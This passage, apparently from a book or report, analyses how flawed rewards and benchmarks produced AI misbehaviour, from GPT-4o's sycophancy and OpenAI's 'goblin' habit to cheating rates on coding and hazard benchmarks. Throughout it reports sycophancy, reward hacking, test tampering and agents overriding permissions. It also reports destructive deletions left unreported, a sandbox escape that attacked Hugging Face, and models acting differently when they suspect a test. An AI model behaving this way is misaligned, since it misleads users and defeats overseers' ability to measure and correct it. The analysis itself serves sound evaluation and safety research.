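An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the thumbs data make up a quarter of the reward and the main signal the rest, the candid answer still scores 0.075 higher overall. If a second change gives another quarter to a signal with the same bias, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher. A developer who tested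 each change separately would see the candid answer score higher both times.

In a shorter account published on April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Users press thumbs-up just after reading an answer, and may not find out for weeks that it encouraged a bad decision. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had criticised the shorter account as thin. Willison (2025) welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good post-mortem, the report engineers write after a system breaks down.

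### Why the tests approved it

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, and had little to do with flattery of ordinary users. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but no test required for release measured sycophancy.

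OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. The success criterion therefore relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would do well on both. Similarly, the boat in CoastRunners did well on a score that served as both its reward and its test.

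OpenAI's expert testers, who talked to the model at length, came closest to finding the fault. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but according to OpenAI none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had to choose between these impressions and good metrics, and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

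The *New York Times* reported a sharper disagreement. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version called HH won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. This account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement. If the newspaper is right, the testers had identified the problem, and OpenAI gave their judgement too little weight.

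OpenAI had already written down its purpose. Its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and agreement with the Spec is one factor the company considers when it chooses rewards. The failure still happened because the combined reward favoured agreeable answers and no required test would have revealed the problem. The episode doesn't show whether explaining a purpose to a learner helps, since OpenAI doesn't report what GPT-4o had learned about the Spec or the reasons behind it.

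OpenAI monitored the new version for two days and by Sunday, April 27, could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and it says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The effect of the new prompt suggests that the model could still be less sycophantic when told to, although OpenAI published no measurements of that effect.

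The restored version gave more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update had caused the problem, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. Vaid traced a difference in cheating to one sentence of instructions by adding and removing that sentence. OpenAI, by contrast, doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Another of the changes was memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

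After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction in the feedback it uses.

### A reward for playful language

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward error in training for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, one of the options users could choose. The personality's instructions called for enthusiasm about science and "playful use of language". To train models to follow them, OpenAI used a reward signal that favoured the Nerdy style. OpenAI did not realise that the signal gave especially high scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures.

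A person checking a few highly scored answers could easily have missed this. As OpenAI says, a single "little goblin" can be charming. The same joke in thousands of answers is a fault, but a grader that scores each answer separately cannot account for the repetition. Abel and colleagues' two-room task was similarly impossible to reward because whether one light should be on depended on the other.

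OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

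The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the model mentioned goblins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was not just repeating an internet trend, which should have appeared more evenly.

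The Nerdy instructions could explain some of the difference without any fault in training. To check the rewards, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The Nerdy reward tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

That figure is the share of datasets with a higher score, and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. A small advantage can have a large effect if training applies it often enough. If each round of training made a rare word 10 percent more common, the word would be about 40 times as common after 39 rounds. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881 percent between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, also about a fortyfold increase.

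### How the goblins got out

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the same neural network writes the answers for every personality. During training, the company tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins with and without those instructions. As mentions rose with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. This is fairly direct evidence that the habit carried over to answers written without the Nerdy instructions.

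Reusing the outputs could then spread the habit further. Developers may keep some of the answers a model produces during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward has made goblins more common in the answers, they also become more common in the examples, and a model trained on those examples mentions goblins even more often.

Once the word is in the training examples, a model learns to copy it whether or not any grader prefers it. If the examples don't include the Nerdy instructions, nothing in them links the word to that personality. A developer who finds the faulty reward therefore has to remove it and also clean the training data.

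OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model. It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search doesn't show how much of the increase these examples caused, since OpenAI doesn't report training a model without them.

The habit also spread unevenly across personalities. PC Gamer reports that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 737 percent under the Quirky personality, 265 percent under Friendly and 64 percent under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. The growth was largest where the instructions probably already encouraged a similar tone. A developer who tested only the Professional personality would have concluded that the model was mentioning goblins less often.

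OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. Most of that drop would have happened even if the model had not changed. If Nerdy users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins at the average rate for those, mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. The next model, GPT-5.5, never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

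For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". PC Gamer called this a band-aid that didn't address the root cause. That criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction only suppresses the model's learned habit. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

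Telling the model what to avoid was the quickest remedy in both episodes, but it changed only the situation the model was responding to. The company still had to restore an earlier model or correct the training to remove the learned behaviour.

### Thousands of complaints

Users also provide evidence about released models. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* is a searchable collection of 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving. They come from bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and from the discussion forums Hacker News and LessWrong. The curators also collect posts from the social network X and records from the AI Incident Database, but leave them out of the published figures.

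A language model sorted the reports into 14 categories of misbehaviour, and the curators published those with a confidence of at least 0.9. A report can belong to several categories. The two largest are overeagerness (1,566 reports) and other misalignment (1,555). Reward hacking has 217, or 6 percent. Adding the separate categories for faked metrics and tampering with tests would bring the total to at most 349, just under 10 percent.

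The curators' essay of the same title, *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, uses the term much more broadly, describing all of the more than three thousand cases as reward hacking. It includes agents that override a user's permissions to finish a job, on the grounds that training rewarded finished work more than respect for safeguards. This explanation is plausible for some cases, and Hacker-Opus shows that rewards can produce such behaviour. But a user sees only what the agent did, not the reward it was trained on. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have learned from its rewards to be reckless, or may have misread the request. The same doubt applies to the 217 cases that the language model labelled as reward hacking.

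The collection also can't show how common these problems are, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint. Even if users reported every problem, an agent with more reports could misbehave less often. For example, an agent with 100 reports from a million sessions would misbehave a tenth as often per session as one with 10 reports from 10,000.

The collection's site describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events", and people report what they notice and what annoys them. Destructive actions account for 17 percent of the reports and test tampering for about 1 percent. That may reflect how often each happens, but a missing database is also much easier to notice than a test that passes when it shouldn't. Users who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it. For the same reason, the share of reports that the collection classes as severe, 3.4 percent, doesn't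 measure how risky it is to use an agent.

The collection is still useful for finding kinds of failure to investigate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overreached and how much it tried to deceive. Twenty-five cases involved some of both. It gives more detail about each case, but a hand-picked list can't show how often failures occur either.

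### What developers know and what they publish

OpenAI's post-mortems provide some evidence unavailable from experiments. An experiment with a planted error can show that a learner will exploit it, but not whether a large developer would make such an error by accident and miss it. The GPT-4o episode shows that this can happen despite several kinds of testing. The goblin episode spanned several months and models, which would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and outsiders lack the training data and reward scores needed to trace it.

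Released models can also fail in ways that nobody thought to test. Few experimenters, for example, would have thought to test for goblins. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only across the full range of real use. She describes a method that uses reasoning models to look for signs of these failures in how users respond.

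But OpenAI did not say in either account how often the behaviour occurred. A 175 percent rise in mentions of goblins could be from 4 to 11 per million responses, or from 4 to 11 per hundred. The company gave no figures for sycophancy.

OpenAI can measure such rates and has published some. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers graded real answers the same way to check how accurate the forecasts had been.

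One of the behaviours was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that this kind of audit would have revealed it before release. In GPT-5.4, it occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, compared with a forecast of 1.7. They attribute most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. The method was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while tests based on prompts that had previously caused trouble were right in 7.

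These rates depend on the graders and exclude business customers and coding agents, but they are much more informative than a percentage increase from an unknown starting point. Because such an audit doesn't depend on whether users liked the answers, it could in principle catch a sycophantic update that had passed an A/B test, provided the graders recognise sycophancy.

Post-mortems also tend to leave out explanations that failed. OpenAI says it ruled out an internet trend as the source of the goblins, but doesn't explain why its reward favoured creatures. A company has more reason to publish an account once it has found a cause. If most published accounts identify a faulty reward as the cause, that may be partly because faulty rewards are easier to trace than other causes.

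Companies report some incidents only after outsiders find them. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this.

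Later that month, OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing such incidents whether or not it has explained or fixed them. With it, the company released six incidents from the previous six months, as Pearl reported in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (2026). In one, an unreleased model had to summarise its work during long tasks so that it could continue later, and 27 times it wrote summaries that acted as improper instructions to its future self. The framework should make unexplained failures more visible, though outsiders still depend on OpenAI to notice an incident and decide that it qualifies.

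## Tests and benchmarks as criteria of success

OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after it did well on most of the company's tests. Many of the tests developers rely on are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. Developers use them to compare models, to decide whether a new version is ready and, at OpenAI, to help judge whether a model is becoming dangerous. Like a reward, a benchmark is a proxy for a purpose, such as useful software, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

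### Tests that reject correct repairs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix, then writes a repair without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, while others check that everything else still works. The repair has to pass all of them.

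OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair problems from an earlier benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair problems survived this review. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers examined each one. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

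In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. One description says that a tool for drawing diagrams of code ignores Python's type hints. The tests for this problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs in one mathematical function together, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only the third.

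The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of the full set. If nobody could pass them honestly and all the others were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent, which left little room for better programming to raise it.

A model can still pass a faulty problem if it has memorised the original repair. The projects are public, and every model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited the details of one repair, including line numbers, when given little more than the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. On such problems, a model that has memorised the repair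 is more likely to pass than one that can only work out a correct repair.

The same fault would do more harm in training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the diagram problem and six of them fix the bug, but only one uses the name `get_annotation`. That attempt earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.125. The five other correct repairs each get a weight of −0.125, the same as the two attempts that failed to fix the bug, and the update makes all seven less likely.

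The figure of 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 often failed. OpenAI's choice of problems also made the audit bad at finding the opposite fault, tests too weak to catch a poor repair. Such tests usually belong to problems that models pass, most of which the audit left out.

### Tests that accept bad ones

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30 percent of the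 tasks are broken.

Most of the faults again led to good work being rejected, because the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. But some tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1 percent according to the agents.

The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A score of 80.3 percent means 587 passes, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Both numbers exceed the number of tasks whose main fault was a weak test (30 and 69), so some of the passes probably came from lucky guesses about missing requirements, or from memory.

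OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has a reason to blame them for its models' failures, but an independent audit supports most of its conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent. OpenAI's two figures are higher, partly because they include tasks that are too easy to pass. Without those tasks, they fall to 23 and 25 percent.

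Models also passed the sound tasks without solving them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

Even a fair test that a model passes without cheating may measure less than users want. METR has compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. In a small 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of 18 real tasks, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. Common problems were missing tests, missing documentation and untidy code.

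In 2026, METR had four maintainers judge 296 repairs that AI agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the benchmark's tests. Because maintainers disagree with one another, METR also had them judge 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these, and METR adjusted its estimate accordingly. The result shows that a pass rate of 80 percent is very different from solving 80 percent of a maintainer's problems. It doesn't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had just one try, whereas a human contributor can respond to a maintainer's comments.

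### Marks for guessing

A benchmark can reward guessing even if its answer key has no errors. Most benchmarks of factual questions give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing scores better on average even when p is 1 percent.

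Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. An answer is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 60 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should respond "I don't know." At 90 percent, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer.

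The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. The first guesses the rest and gets ten right, while the second leaves them blank. Under ordinary marking, the first model scores 60 points and the second 50. With t = 0.75, the first model loses 120 points for its 40 errors and scores −60, while the second still scores 50.

Real models have differed in how often they decline to answer when unsure. In joint tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined up to 70 percent of the questions they were unsure about, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Ordinary marking would give the Claude models no credit for the errors they avoided.

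Kalai and colleagues want the penalty for wrong answers added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate test for made-up answers would have little effect while the main rankings still reward guessing. Someone also has to choose the confidence threshold t, and the right value depends on the purpose, because a wrong guess does little harm in a pub quiz and a lot in a hospital.

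The prompt also needs to include the confidence threshold, t, because the model can't infer it from the question alone. At 60 percent confidence, the model should answer if t is 0.5 and decline if t is 0.75. Stating the threshold helps little if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A model that is 90 percent confident in answers that are right only 60 percent of the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose points, although training on the penalised score would discourage such answers.

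### Three results for one model

METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that it had found cheating unusually often. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

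An invented example shows why the choice can matter so much. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in three and cheats in three.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Are 16-hour tasks within the horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 4 of 10 (40%) | No |
| Left out | 4 of 7 (57%) | Yes |
| Counts as success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Yes |

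In the second and third rows, the horizon is above 16 hours, but METR has few tasks long enough to measure it precisely. A month earlier, METR had warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The two larger figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore rough extrapolations.

How a benchmark scores cheating affects what it measures. Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model will do as instructed, which is what an employer would want to know. But it can understate ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can get past the grader. Excluding the attempts works only if the model would have succeeded on those tasks as often as on the others, which is doubtful because agents tend to cheat more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants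 reference solutions and hidden tests where agents can find them, found this pattern across five systems, including one running GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR had found cheating on its own tasks a year earlier. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code or undermining the task's set-up. An evaluator that checks only the final score will unknowingly put such runs in the third row of the table.

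The measured rate of cheating also depends on what counts as cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) covers 1,300 attempts at very long software jobs. In 13.8 percent of them, the agent did at least one thing that looked like an exploit. In 10.2 percent, it submitted work containing a clear way round the checks. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these submissions, so the rate of successful cheating was zero. All three rates are correct, so a developer who wanted to look good could report only the zero.

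For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling rates from different protocols. It recommends that a report state what it counts, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs were done, and how the evaluators decided what was an exploit. Readers also need to know whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed.

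### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to find the benchmark's answers. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

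What an evaluator should fix depends on whether agents are searching for the answers or trying to learn how the scorer works. Storing the answers somewhere safe removes the reason to search for them, but an agent trying to learn how the scorer works may keep probing as long as it can't tell what will earn a pass. Knowledge of the scorer can also help on tasks that have no answer key, because an agent can pass by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. The behaviour resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, though METR had to infer the motive from what the agents did and wrote.

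Inferences about a model's beliefs from its written reasoning can be wrong. After its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic first reported, based on the models' reasoning, that they had believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote.

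### Gray Swan's tracker

Most figures on how often models cheat come from the companies that make them. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public alternative, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, with 17 benchmarks. Its test of reward hacking spreads the 25 scenarios over 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Faisal reports these rates:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
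| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's own announcement gives slightly different figures for the best models, 0.7 to 9.5 percent for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

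The test defines reward hacking broadly, to include tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. That is a serious fault, but it resembles recklessness more than an attempt to deceive a grader.

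The sample is only 125 attempts (25 scenarios, each run five times), so a single cheat would give a rate of 0.8 percent. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The test can separate models near the top of the table from those near the bottom, but it can't reliably rank the best few.

Gray Swan also has business ties to some of the companies it ranks. Its *Latest News* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its security platform, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. It also publishes the underlying results, so outsiders can check them.

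Other benchmarks partly support this ranking. In *SWE-Marathon*, which tested older models, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a clear exploit in 0.5 percent of 200 attempts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had by far the highest rate in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did worst among the heavily tested models in *SWE-Marathon*, at 26 percent. OpenAI may have improved its models since, or they may do better on tasks like Gray Swan's.

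How often agents cheat varies greatly between tasks. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents tried to improve another model's benchmark scores. An automatic judge flagged most runs on a function-calling benchmark for cheating, but no agent cheated on a set of competition mathematics problems. The method also varied between models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 looked at which test questions had failed and wrote training examples to cover them. The GPT models seldom did this. In three of their four cases of cheating, they repeated the same training with different random seeds and kept the best result. A benchmark that checks for only one of these methods would make one group of models seem honest.

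### Better goals or better recognition of tests?

A model with a low cheating rate may have learned to do what its users want even when a shortcut is available, or it may have recognised the scenario as a test. For example, one model might cheat in 4 percent of all its work, while another cheats in 2 percent of cases when it suspects a test and 20 percent when it doesn't. If the second model recognises nine in ten test scenarios, its measured rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent. The test gives almost the same result for both models, but in ordinary work the second could cheat up to five times as often as the first.

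Recognizing a test can also raise the measured rate of harmful actions, because a model may think that nothing it does in a test can hurt anyone. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might hold back on the real internet, in which case their rate there would be lower than 30 percent. But Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as a simulation and then attacked it, so the newer models' statements alone are weak evidence that they would hold back.

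Evaluators can learn more by varying the evidence that a scenario is real and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic replayed the original incident from various points, with edits that made it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The same method would help with Gray Swan's scenarios. If a model's rate stayed at 4 percent whether a scenario looked artificial or real, recognising the test would be a poor explanation for its good behaviour.

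A low cheating rate may also reflect tasks that the model can do honestly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks down Beam's results on Gray Swan's test. One hacking exercise had a solution within the permitted scope, and Beam stayed within that scope in all five attempts. When the only solution lay outside the scope, Beam went outside it in four attempts out of five. A test with nine solvable exercises for each unsolvable one would give Beam a rate of about 8 percent, while an equal mix would give 40 percent. Five attempts is also a very small sample, and a model that cheats 45 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of not cheating in any of them.

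The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports this explanation. It tested 13 models on tasks that required several tools, and models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A more capable model can solve more of any fixed set of tasks honestly, so it may cheat less often even if it is just as willing to cheat when stuck. This may be one reason *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

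Ability can't fully explain why models cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of two closely related models, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The extra training seems to have made cheating more common, even though it should have made the model better at solving problems. Instructions also had some effect in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, where telling agents not to cheat lowered the rate, but not to zero.

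The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent on the same scenarios is too wide to be chance, and differences in how well models spot a test would have to be very large to explain all of it. Training has probably made some models less inclined to cheat, at least in situations like these. The low rates are much weaker evidence about situations no evaluator has tried. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its scope. Its models could therefore pass every test it had without facing the choice they later got wrong.
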